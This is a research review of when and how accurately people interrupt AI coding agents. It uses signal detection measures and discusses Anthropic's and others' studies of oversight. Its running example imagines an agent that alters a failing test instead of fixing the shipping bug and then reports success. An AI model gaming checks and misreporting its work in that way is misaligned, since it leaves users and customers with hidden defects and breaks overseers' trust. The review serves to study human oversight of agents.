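# How expertise, familiarity with the task and attitudes to automation affect when people interrupt AI agents

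## What counts as an early and accurate interruption

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or clicking on web pages. People usually supervise the agents they use, whether by watching every action or by glancing at the screen now and then, and they can stop an agent whose work is going wrong. Lawmakers and safety researchers rely heavily on that ability. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard.

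Supervisors differ in how soon they stop an agent that has gone wrong and in how often they are right to stop it. These differences might be predictable from what a person knows about the task, the project and the agent, or from their general attitude to automation. Novices are an especially important case because they could stop agents that are working correctly, let real mistakes through, or do both. Counting interruptions is not enough to tell these failures apart, so we also need a definition of a good interruption.

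### A running agent and the ways to step in

Much of the evidence comes from programmers. Anthropic describes the work of its coding agent, Claude Code, as a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, repeated until the task is done. Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's code. The test checks that orders over $50 ship free, but the program charges $5 for shipping. The agent reads the test (step 1), reads the shipping function (step 2), runs the test to see it fail (step 3), edits a file (step 4), runs the test again (step 5) and writes a summary (step 6). These steps make up one turn, which runs from the user's message until the agent finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it.

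At step 4, the agent should correct the shipping function. Suppose it instead changes the test to expect a $5 charge. The test passes, the agent reports success in its summary, and the shop keeps overcharging its customers. Step 4 is a deviation, an action that departs from what the user wants or will make the result wrong. It is also a silent defect, because it causes no error message or failed test.

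The developer can refuse permission for the edit if the settings allow it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes*. In plan mode, it proposes changes before making them, and the user can send the plan back.

She can also interrupt in the middle of the turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 recorded coding sessions, includes a case in which a user asked for an update to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Or she can take over, stopping the agent and correcting the function by hand. Refusals, stops and takeovers all happen while the turn is still open, and all are interruptions in the broad sense of overriding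 an agent at work.

Once the turn has ended, the user can no longer interrupt the agent and can only push back. Baumann and colleagues sort pushback into corrections ("you changed the wrong file"), rejections ("undo that") and failure reports ("it still crashes"). In their Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%. The pushback figure is less reliable because a language model classified the messages, whereas the log records interruptions directly. On a test set, the model's labels matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

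Permission settings affect how often users need to interrupt. A user in Manual mode can block a bad edit by declining the agent's request, without interrupting, while a user who has turned on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking, has to notice the edit and stop it. Early in 2026, new Claude Code users approved each action by default. Recent versions start interactive sessions in an automatic mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. The same person with the same judgment would therefore leave different records of interruptions under the two defaults.

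### Four differences between supervisors

Suppose a senior engineer has written payment software in Java for fifteen years, maintains her company's billing system, and has worked with a coding agent every day for a year. Her team now wants part of the billing system in Rust, a language she has never used.

Her *task expertise*, or knowledge of the subject of the task, is uneven. She knows payments thoroughly, so she will see at once that the agent rounds refunds the wrong way. But she does not know Rust, so she will probably not notice if the agent uses `unwrap`, a Rust method that crashes the program when a value is missing, in a place where values are routinely missing.

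*Codebase familiarity* is knowledge of one software project, including its structure, conventions and history. A developer who knows the codebase remembers that the billing system stores every amount in whole cents because decimals once caused a rounding error. A Rust expert who joined last week would catch a misused `unwrap` but wouldn't know about this billing convention.

Her *agent experience*, meaning how long or how often she has used AI agents, helps her with neither. But she has learned from it that a long silence usually means the agent is reading files, and that a third attempt at the same failing command usually means it is stuck.

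Finally, her *attitude toward automation* could affect when she stops the agent. Given the same evidence, she might stop it sooner if she distrusts automated systems on principle, or later if she trusts them readily.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish the ability to detect errors from the readiness to report them, and argue that a person's characteristics may affect either. One would expect knowledge to affect the ability to detect errors, and attitude to affect how bad the work must look before a person interrupts, but this is a guess. A gap in knowledge might also change readiness. For example, an engineer who knows that she does not know Rust might let everything pass out of deference, or stop the agent at every unfamiliar line.

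### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, makes these ideas precise. It classifies each turn by what the agent and the user did.

| | The agent has deviated | The agent is working correctly |
|---|---|---|
| **The user stops it** | Hit | False alarm |
| **The user lets it run** | Miss | Correct rejection |

The theory assumes that a supervisor forms, from everything on the screen, some impression of how wrong the work looks. Correct work sometimes looks odd and deviating work sometimes looks fine, so the impressions from the two kinds of turn form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is the person's *sensitivity*, written d'. The person interrupts when the impression passes a certain point, and the position of that point is the *criterion*, written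 c. Two rates are enough to estimate both:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of deviating turns that the user stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct turns that the user stops. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means the user stops correct and deviating turns equally often. A positive c means the user leans toward letting the agent run. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formulas to people checking AI-written text, where a hit is a corrected error and a false alarm is a true statement that the checker changed.

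Now suppose that two users each supervise 100 turns, of which 10 deviate.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Deviating turns stopped, of 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Correct turns stopped, of 90 | 9 | 4 |
| Share of all turns interrupted | 12% | 12% |
| Hit rate | 30% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 4.4% |
| Sensitivity d' | 0.76 | 2.5 |
| Criterion c | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Share of interruptions justified | 25% | 67% |

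For A, z(30%) is −0.52 and z(10%) is −1.28, a difference of 0.76. For B, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(4.4%) is −1.70, a difference of about 2.5. Both users interrupt 12% of turns, so their interruption rate doesn't distinguish them, but two thirds of B's interruptions are justified, compared with a quarter of A's. A still does better than chance, because a user who interrupted 12% of turns at random would be right one time in ten.

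A has a higher criterion (c) than B and is therefore more reluctant to interrupt, even though A makes more than twice as many false alarms. Those false alarms come from A's inability to tell the two kinds of turn apart. Advising A to "step in more" would therefore help little, because to reach B's hit rate of 80% with a sensitivity of 0.76, A would have to stop about 48 of the 90 correct turns.

Simpler scores, such as the share of right calls, are misleading here. A makes the right call in 84 of 100 turns and B in 94, but a user who never interrupts makes it in 90, more than A. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, where the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI do not show whether a system has shifted people's threshold for evidence. Counting only hits is also misleading because, as Peh and colleagues point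 out, it rewards suspicion, since a user who interrupts every turn catches every mistake.

Where the criterion ought to sit depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard result, which for agents reads as follows. A user should interrupt once the evidence is β* times likelier to come from a deviating turn than from a correct one, where

β* = [P(correct) / P(deviating)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

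V_CR and V_H are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. In the example, the first fraction is 90/10, or 9. If the stakes on both sides are equal, the evidence should favor a deviation by nine to one before a person interrupts. If a missed mistake matters nine times as much as a needless stop, as it might well on a live billing system, evidence that favors neither side is enough. Two people can therefore interrupt at very different rates and both be right if their stakes differ, for example when one supervises a prototype and the other a payroll.

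The estimates are also reliable only with a fair number of deviations. If B had caught seven of the ten instead of eight, d' would be 2.2, and with nine it would be 3.0. A hit rate of 0 or 100% makes z infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues recommend, is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of deviating turns (and likewise for false alarms), so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5/11, or 95%.

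### How early is early

The natural measure of timing is the number of steps or seconds from the agent's first deviating action to the interruption. In the shipping example, the agent first deviates at step 4, when it edits the test. A developer who stops it during step 5 is one step late, and may be sixty seconds late if the test suite runs slowly.

The number of steps between a mistake and the interruption shows how much further work the agent has based on the mistake, and so roughly how much there is to undo, while the number of seconds shows how quickly the person reacted. An agent can read a dozen files in the time it takes someone to read one paragraph, so a quick reaction may still come many steps late.

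Delay can be measured only for hits, so average delays can mislead. Someone who notices only glaring mistakes will stop those quickly and miss the rest, so their average delay will be shorter than that of a careful colleague who also catches subtle mistakes after some thought. An average delay therefore means little unless it is reported with the hit rate or compared only on mistakes that both people caught.

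Users often have very little time to interrupt an agent early. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and about 20 seconds in the sessions of Baumann and colleagues. Gaube and colleagues hold that a person can intervene only if they understand that something is wrong and have the control to act on it. In a 20-second turn, the chance to act may pass before the user understands the problem. Strictly, a developer who lets such a turn finish and then writes "you changed the test, not the function" has missed the chance to interrupt, though she has still caught the mistake. A careful study would record separately whether the user stopped the agent, caught the deviation afterwards, or never noticed it. Early interruption matters most in the longest turns. In the sessions of Baumann and colleagues, one turn in a thousand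 ran for 55 minutes or more.

### Three hard cases

An expert may interrupt an agent before it acts on a mistaken plan. For example, an agent announces that it will "update the expected value in the test", and an experienced developer stops it before it touches any file. A strict scorer would count this as a false alarm because no file has changed, even though it may be the best piece of supervision in the session. The sensible fix is to treat a written plan as an action. A plan that contains the mistake is then the first deviation, and stopping the agent there counts as a hit with no delay.

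Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last thing Claude Code did before the user interrupted was present a finished plan, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Claude Code waits for approval at that point, so some of these interruptions may simply be refusals of a plan, and some may come from users who had a better idea rather than foresaw a fault.

Judging whether an interruption was accurate is harder when there is no written plan and the developer stops the agent merely because it has opened the wrong file. The interruption prevents anyone from seeing whether the agent would have gone on to make the mistake. An experimenter can find out by running a copy of the agent from the same point, several times if necessary, but this can't be done with an ordinary log.

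Users sometimes stop an agent because they have changed their minds. Halfway through the repair, for example, the developer decides that the shop should drop free shipping altogether, and stops the agent, whose work was correct when it was done. A study of accuracy should exclude this interruption. Counting it as a hit would imply that the agent had made a mistake, and counting it as a false alarm would imply that the developer had misjudged the agent, when the developer wasn't judging its work at all.

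That rule requires distinguishing a new goal from an old one that was badly worded. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tests how web agents cope with interruptions, separates interruptions that add a requirement, those that correct a mistaken request and those that withdraw a condition. A user who corrects a mistaken request still has the same goal, so an agent that followed the faulty wording deviated from that goal. Stopping the agent counts as a hit under the definition of a deviation, although the instructions were at fault rather than the agent.

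*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) shows one way to distinguish an agent's errors from a user's changes of mind. It reconstructs from each recorded session the outcomes the user wanted, the criteria for each (for instance, that a fix must not skip the failing test), and the circumstances that led the user to raise or drop a request. Researchers can then check an action against the criteria that applied when the agent took it. Published rates of pushback do not separate errors from changes of mind. Baumann and colleagues instructed their classifier to count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, along with complaints about real errors.

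If an impatient developer stops an agent that is working correctly but slowly and does the job herself, the interruption counts as a false alarm, even if it was a reasonable use of her time. Stopping an agent stuck in a loop counts as a hit, because the agent is no longer doing what it was asked to do. Interruptions should be scored by the state of the agent's work, not by the user's motive. An impatient user will sometimes get credit for a hit by stopping an agent that happens to have deviated, but impatience leads users to stop good turns as often as bad ones, so over many turns the lucky hits and false alarms cancel out in d'.

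Cases of these kinds make up a good part of all interruptions. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7%, the user had received enough help to go on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. Only the largest group looks much like hits, though a user who adds context may be preventing a mistake the agent has not yet made.

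### Why usage logs cannot show misses

A usage log records every interruption but doesn't identify misses, because a turn that the user lets run looks the same whether the work was sound or the user overlooked a mistake. The log would show twelve interruptions each for users A and B. With some effort, a researcher could read those twenty-four cases, judge which were justified, and recover the 25% and the 67%. But the seven deviations that A let through would be unmarked among 88 uninterrupted turns, and without them the researcher couldn't calculate the hit rate, d' or c. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt more often than new ones, but the rate alone could not show whether they caught more mistakes, raised more false alarms, or had stopped approving actions one by one.

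In machine learning, this problem is called selective labels. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a human decision often determines whether anyone observes the true outcome. Medical screening tests have the same problem, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Counting only the biopsied patients suggests that the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are typical of everyone with the same scan result, about 50 patients with normal scans have cancer, and the scan catches only about 57% of cancers. An interruption draws attention to a turn much as an abnormal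 scan draws attention to a patient, while most of the turns that users let run are never checked.

Agents make it harder to judge whether an interruption was needed, because they sometimes correct their own mistakes. For example, a coding agent may repair a bad edit unprompted after a test fails. If the user stops the turn first, no one can see whether the agent would have done so.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to examine 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The 79% figure does not apply directly to agents, because the chats were from 2023 and 2024 and most were a single question and answer. Among the longer conversations, the share fell to 50%. When newer models answered a sample of the same questions, they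 failed much less often, but most of the remaining failures were still silent. Programmers are plainly less quiet, since they push back after nearly half of all turns. Users who said nothing did not necessarily miss the failure, because some may have noticed it and left.

Coding logs are also incomplete because people leave. Baumann and colleagues point out that when a developer abandons an agent's output entirely, the session never enters their collection, so the collection is missing some of the worst failures, including ones the developer recognized.

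To measure sensitivity, researchers need to know the quality of each turn, whether or not the user interrupted it. They can have someone check every turn afterwards, including the uneventful ones, or they can plant mistakes in advance. Peh and colleagues use code to insert errors after the model has replied, because the model refused when told to state a falsehood. They also include true but surprising statements alongside the errors. The equivalent for an agent would be a correct action that looks wrong, such as deleting an obsolete file. If a supervisor catches the mistakes but lets this action go ahead, that is evidence that they can tell the two apart, which caught mistakes alone can't provide.

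## How experience with an agent changes how often people interrupt it

The main evidence on how supervision changes with practice comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code users, published in February 2026. Experienced users more often let the agent run without asking for their permission, and they also interrupted it more often. People may well become better supervisors as they get used to an agent, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence of this because several other changes would also produce it.

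### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic studied interactive Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, and measured experience by how many previous sessions a user had. It included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Publication came five months after that date, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. "Experienced" therefore means very heavy users with a few months of practice. A programmer with twenty years' experience who installed Claude Code last week counts as new, as does someone who has used a rival agent for a year.

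Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Full auto-approve also became more common with experience, rising from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off among the heaviest users, but the estimates for that group are too uncertain to confirm this.

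Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent partway, while experienced users let it work and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic suggests, more tentatively, that experienced users also have a better sense of when to step in. It concludes that the two trends together indicate "some form of active monitoring", so experienced users have not necessarily given up oversight. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them, and that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

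The modest conclusion is reasonable, since people who auto-approve everything and walk away wouldn't interrupt one turn in eleven. But Anthropic plotted auto-approval and interruptions separately, so the two averages may not describe the same people. Perhaps some heavy users auto-approve and rarely watch, while others keep approving actions themselves and also interrupt often. That would produce the same curves even if nobody had switched from approving actions to interrupting.

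### The argument for better supervision

To get from a higher interruption rate to better supervision, one has to assume all of the following:

1. The same people interrupt more as they gain experience.
2. Their agents do not go wrong more often than before.
3. Their agents do not run for longer without asking permission.
4. They have not simply replaced refusals with interruptions.
5. The extra interruptions mostly stop turns that have deviated.

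Anthropic's data leave room to doubt every one of these.

People who keep using a tool may differ from those who leave. Suppose that of every 100 new users, 80 are casual and interrupt 4% of turns, while 20 are demanding and interrupt 9%. Assuming they all run the same number of turns, the overall rate is 5%. If the casual users all leave before their fiftieth session, the rate rises to 9% even though nobody has changed their behavior. But if the people who interrupt most are the most frustrated and quit first, the averages would understate any increase among those who stay. Researchers could check whether individuals change by following the same accounts from their tenth session to their 750th.

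A comparison of new and experienced users would also have to account for when their sessions took place. Someone who signed up in the autumn could reach 750 sessions only months later, after both the product and the models had changed, whereas new users' sessions are spread over the whole period.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks, on which an agent goes wrong more often. Anthropic raises this possibility in a footnote, and its other results make it more likely. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, people interrupted more often as tasks grew more complex. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users. It offers this as one reason why, on its API (the service through which other companies build on Claude), 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with only 67% on highly complex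 ones. This is a guess, because Anthropic couldn't see how experienced those users were. If Anthropic is right, experienced users would interrupt more even if they supervised exactly as novices do. The study's main text breaks interruptions down by complexity and by experience separately, so it doesn't show how much of the rise with experience remains among tasks of equal difficulty.

### Longer runs between permission requests

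When auto-approve is on, people can block an action only by interrupting the agent, so a shift toward auto-approve would raise the interruption rate even if people's vigilance stayed the same.

A rough calculation shows how much of the rise this could explain. Treat the share of auto-approved sessions as a share of turns, and suppose that users of every level of experience interrupt at one rate, *a*, with auto-approve on and at another, *m*, with it off. Then

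0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

which gives *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. To account for the whole rise, people would have to interrupt one turn in five with auto-approve on and one in a hundred with it off. A gap that wide is hard to believe, especially as Baumann and colleagues found similar interruption rates whether the agent wrote all of the committed code or none of it. So the move to full auto-approve probably explains some of the rise and leaves a good deal over.

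However, people can also reduce permission requests without turning on full auto-approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These users' agents run longer between requests even in sessions that would not count as fully auto-approved, and heavy users have had the most time to accumulate such rules.

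Anthropic acknowledges that its product's design may have produced some of the pattern. At the time of the study, everyone began with approvals and could only move away from them. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making automatic mode the default, which makes a useful comparison possible. If people who start under the new default interrupt close to 9% of turns in their first week, the settings explain most of the original difference. If they start near 5% and climb, experience explains more of it. The comparison would be imperfect because the reviewing model blocks some bad actions before the user has a reason to interrupt.

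### Refused permission requests

If new users mostly refuse the agent's requests for approval and experienced users mostly stop it while it is working, the rise in interruptions may not mean that people step in more often. The main text of Anthropic's study does not say whether refusals count as interruptions. It does explain that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, which suggests that refusals are not counted.

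Logs can fail to distinguish refusals from interruptions. Anthropic's telemetry for Cowork, another of its agent products, records every permission decision as a separate event and marks whether the user rejected the request or aborted. But according to a user's bug report, *Interrupted terminal tool result can't distinguish "cancelled at approval prompt" vs "cancelled mid-execution"*, the agent in Cursor, a rival coding tool, receives the same message whether the user dismissed a command before it ran or stopped it partway through. A researcher who counted those messages would count refusals and interruptions together.

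Refusals are rare per request but could still be common per turn. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. At the lower refusal rate, 3%, new users who typically get two requests per turn would refuse at least one in about 6% of turns. If those are different turns from the 5% that new users interrupt, they override the agent in 11% of turns, more than the 9% that experienced users interrupt. This doesn't show that novices step in more, because experienced users refuse some requests too, but it does show that counting refusals could reverse the comparison. Neither article breaks refusals down by experience.

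The August article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex. It could also mean that most prompts are for harmless commands that developers have no opinion about, while a plan gives them something to disagree with.

Anthropic also directly compared human approval with its automatic mode in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

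Because the experimenters planted the danger, 13.6% is a true hit rate, which usage logs cannot provide. Anthropic did not publish a matching false-alarm rate. If the testers refused 3% of harmless requests, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests in general, their sensitivity (d') would be about 0.8, which is poor. The testers may have been less careful than people doing their own jobs, since they were working in an unfamiliar environment on projects that were not theirs. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with its own reviewing model. Still, the setting alone does not easily explain a hit rate this low.

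If people who approve every action catch few of the dangerous ones, experienced users may lose little when they stop approving each one. That would support Anthropic's view that requiring approval for each action adds friction without necessarily adding safety. But the testers did worse as they saw more prompts. Practice of this kind still seems to dull attention, although repetition within a session is not the same as months of use, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier than the rest.

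Fatigue could also explain some of the rise in auto-approval, which Anthropic interprets as steadily growing trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that permission decisions depend partly on familiarity with the agent, but warn tool makers that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired rather than content.

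### Whether the extra interruptions caught more mistakes

Even if the same people, on the same tasks and with the same settings, did interrupt more often, they might not be catching more mistakes. The interruption rate mixes three quantities. If *p* is the share of turns in which the agent deviates, then

interruption rate = *p* × hit rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

The following invented users show how many routes lead from 5% to 9%.

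| | Turns that deviate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d' | Turns interrupted | Interruptions justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 10% | 32% | 2% | 1.6 | 5% | 64% |
| Better judgment | 10% | 72% | 2% | 2.6 | 9% | 80% |
| Same judgment, readier to stop | 10% | 47% | 4.8% | 1.6 | 9% | 52% |
| Same judgment, harder tasks | 23% | 32% | 2% | 1.6 | 9% | 83% |
| Worse judgment | 10% | 32% | 6.4% | 1.1 | 9% | 36% |

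Someone who has learned to recognize an agent's mistakes and someone who has only become quicker to stop it can both end up with an interruption rate of 9%. The quicker user catches more mistakes than a new user but also raises more than twice as many false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed mistake does.

To tell the user with harder tasks from the one with better judgment, a researcher would also have to examine the turns that nobody interrupted. The share of interruptions that were justified is not enough to distinguish them, because it rises for anyone when more turns go wrong. The user with harder tasks has the highest share, 83%, despite supervising exactly as the new user does.

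Anthropic reported the reasons for interruptions for all users together, so they do not show why experienced users interrupt more often. About a third of interruptions involved missing technical context or corrections. If that share were the same at every level of experience, these would account for only about 1.3 of the extra four percentage points. But the mix of reasons could easily change with experience. Heavy users may get better at spotting errors, or they may learn to stop the agent once it has done the part they need, which would add to the interruptions by people who had received enough help. The five published reasons also cover only 68% of interruptions, and Claude assigned them without a person reading the sessions.

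Developers put more weight on the agent's mistakes when they explain why they interrupt it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. These percentages count the developers who gave each reason, not the interruptions it led to, so someone who usually stops the agent out of impatience could still be among the 65%.

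Wu and colleagues used the same survey to test whether developers who give their agents more freedom compensate by checking more carefully elsewhere, and found no sign that they do. They compared how much autonomy developers granted in each kind of work, such as planning or testing, with how often they approved each kind of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 pairings, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, though the correlations were modest, between 0.16 and 0.43. A separate comparison of autonomy in each kind of work with the use of particular safeguards found no significant link in any of 110 pairings. All of the answers were self-reported.

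Anthropic's account could still be right, because watching an agent work is different from reviewing its requests, and 57% of the developers said they watch the output and intervene when needed. But if people who loosened one check usually tightened another, this kind of survey should have shown some sign of it. Direct evidence on accuracy is no more encouraging, since experience with agents did not predict who found the defects in one experiment.

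### Why interventions fell inside Anthropic

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Many of those employees must have been gaining experience over the same months, so the fall seems at first to contradict the trend among public users.

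The two trends may differ partly because the public figures count interruptions per turn, while the internal ones count interventions per session. A 108-turn session with interruptions in 5% of turns contains 5.4 interruptions, while a 37-turn session with interruptions in 9% of turns contains 3.3. If people came to need fewer turns to finish a job, the same group could interrupt a larger share of turns but intervene fewer times per session. "Interventions" may also be a broader category than interruptions, and could include corrections that people send after the agent has finished.

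More importantly, the public study compares users with more and less experience, whereas the internal figures follow one company over five months in which Claude Code improved. People have less reason to interrupt an agent that makes fewer mistakes. For example, the user with better judgment in the table interrupts 9% of turns when 10% of them deviate. If a new model reduced deviations to 3% of turns, the same user would interrupt only 4%, assuming they caught the same share of mistakes and raised false alarms at the same rate.

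The doubled success rate makes this a likely explanation for the fall in interventions inside Anthropic. It is not conclusive, because Claude judged which sessions had succeeded and could have missed the same silent defects that employees missed. In that case, some of the fall would be due to employees failing to notice defects.

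## How knowledge of the task shapes the steering of coding agents

Someone who has used coding agents for months can still be a beginner at accounting or Rust, so interruption rates grouped by experience with agents don't show how expertise in the task affects interruptions. The largest study of the effects of task expertise, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users who seemed to know their subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. But the main text gives no interruption or correction rate for any level of expertise, so we can only infer how these users steered the agent.

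### How a model rated expertise

Anthropic had a Claude model read each transcript and rate how well the user seemed to know the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The model looked at how precisely the user framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and which of them tended to correct the other. The rating reflects the user's knowledge of the task in that session rather than their career experience, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catches the case it mishandles at month-end.

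Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Much of this gap seems to come from the kind of work that experts bring. When Anthropic controlled for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions, compared with about 140% more without the controls.

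An agent may run for a long time because the user has told it exactly what to build, or because the user has told it very little. Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Claude took about eight actions per turn when the user kept control of execution, and about 16 when the user left nearly all of the planning to Claude.

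### Success, and recovery from trouble

Anthropic's strictest outcome measure is "verified success". A session qualifies if a model judges that the user achieved the goal and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. The rate of verified success was 15% for novice sessions and 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. At least partial success was much more common, at 77% for novices and 91–92% from intermediate up. On both measures, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate.

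These figures are adjusted rates. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, band of estimated value, month and subject, and matched users on whether they had a software job. Differences in the work experts choose are therefore a much weaker explanation for the results. But two repairs on the same subject and in the same value band can still differ in how easy they are to describe. A well-defined problem is easier to solve, and it is also easier to give precise directions for, which raises the expertise rating.

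The gap between novices and experts was proportionally larger when something went wrong. Anthropic counted a session as troubled if it contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a dissatisfied user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of their troubled sessions, and experts in 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if a model classified it as a failure and it produced no code, so the label includes both novices who gave up on fixable problems and those who sensibly left hopeless sessions.

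Looking only at troubled sessions also creates a selection problem, because experts get into trouble less often and do so on harder work. By Anthropic's estimate, the work in experts' troubled sessions was worth about twice as much as the work in novices'. Anthropic suggests that this may explain part of the gap in recovery, but it should bias the comparison against experts. Suppose that novices and experts each run 100 easy and 100 hard sessions. Novices hit trouble in 40 of the easy ones and 80 of the hard ones, and experts in 10 and 40. In both groups, half of the troubled easy sessions recover and a tenth of the troubled hard ones. Novices would then recover 28 of 120 sessions (23%) and experts 9 of 50 (18%), though the two groups are equally good at recovering. If harder problems are harder to rescue, the published gap understates experts' advantage in recovering.

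A different selection effect favors experts. User pushback counts as evidence of failure, so a demanding expert who complains about a fairly healthy session can put it in the troubled group, where it is easy to rescue. If a novice overlooks the same flaws, the session stays out of that group unless something visibly breaks. The published figures are not enough to determine which of the two biases is larger.

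### Why the rating cannot show that experts correct more

Suppose two equally knowledgeable programmers give Claude the same request. Claude gets everything right for the first, who thanks it, but mishandles an edge case for the second, who points this out. The second programmer has now shown one of the three signs of expertise that the rating model uses, while the first has had no occasion to. If a researcher then sorted sessions by rated expertise and counted corrections, the "experts" would correct the agent more often even if they knew no more than the others, because corrections count toward the rating.

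Mistaken corrections make it harder to judge a user's knowledge from a transcript. A user who confidently tells the agent to undo a correct change has raised a false alarm, but a model that reads the transcript may mistake the confidence for knowledge. That is about the most damaging error a rating could make when the question is whether novices stop agents that are working correctly.

The results on success have a milder version of the same problem. Asking Claude to verify its work can raise a user's expertise rating, and it also tends to produce the passing tests that count as hard evidence of success. Some of the gap between 15% and 28–33% could therefore reflect a habit of asking for tests. This affects the gap in partial success less, because partial success doesn't require hard evidence. But a model still judged both the user and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that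 went smoothly may have made its user look competent.

Anthropic found that experts hit trouble less often than novices, even though its method should bias the result the other way. The method counts a correction as a sign of both expertise and trouble, which should make expert sessions more likely to be classed as troubled. Either the experts' sessions contained far fewer errors and failed tests, or the experts had less to complain about. Both would suggest that experts avoid some problems before they arise.

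Researchers could remove most of the circularity by testing users' knowledge beforehand. An easier option is to rate expertise from the opening prompt alone, before the agent has done anything the user might correct. That rating would be noisier, but it couldn't depend on how the session turned out.

### The "expert nitpicker"

Baumann and colleagues also sorted their sessions by the user's behavior. In the most common type, the user is an "expert nitpicker" who has a stable goal and keeps making precise technical corrections. A "vague requester" gives broad instructions and leaves the decisions to the agent, and a "mind changer" changes the goal partway through.

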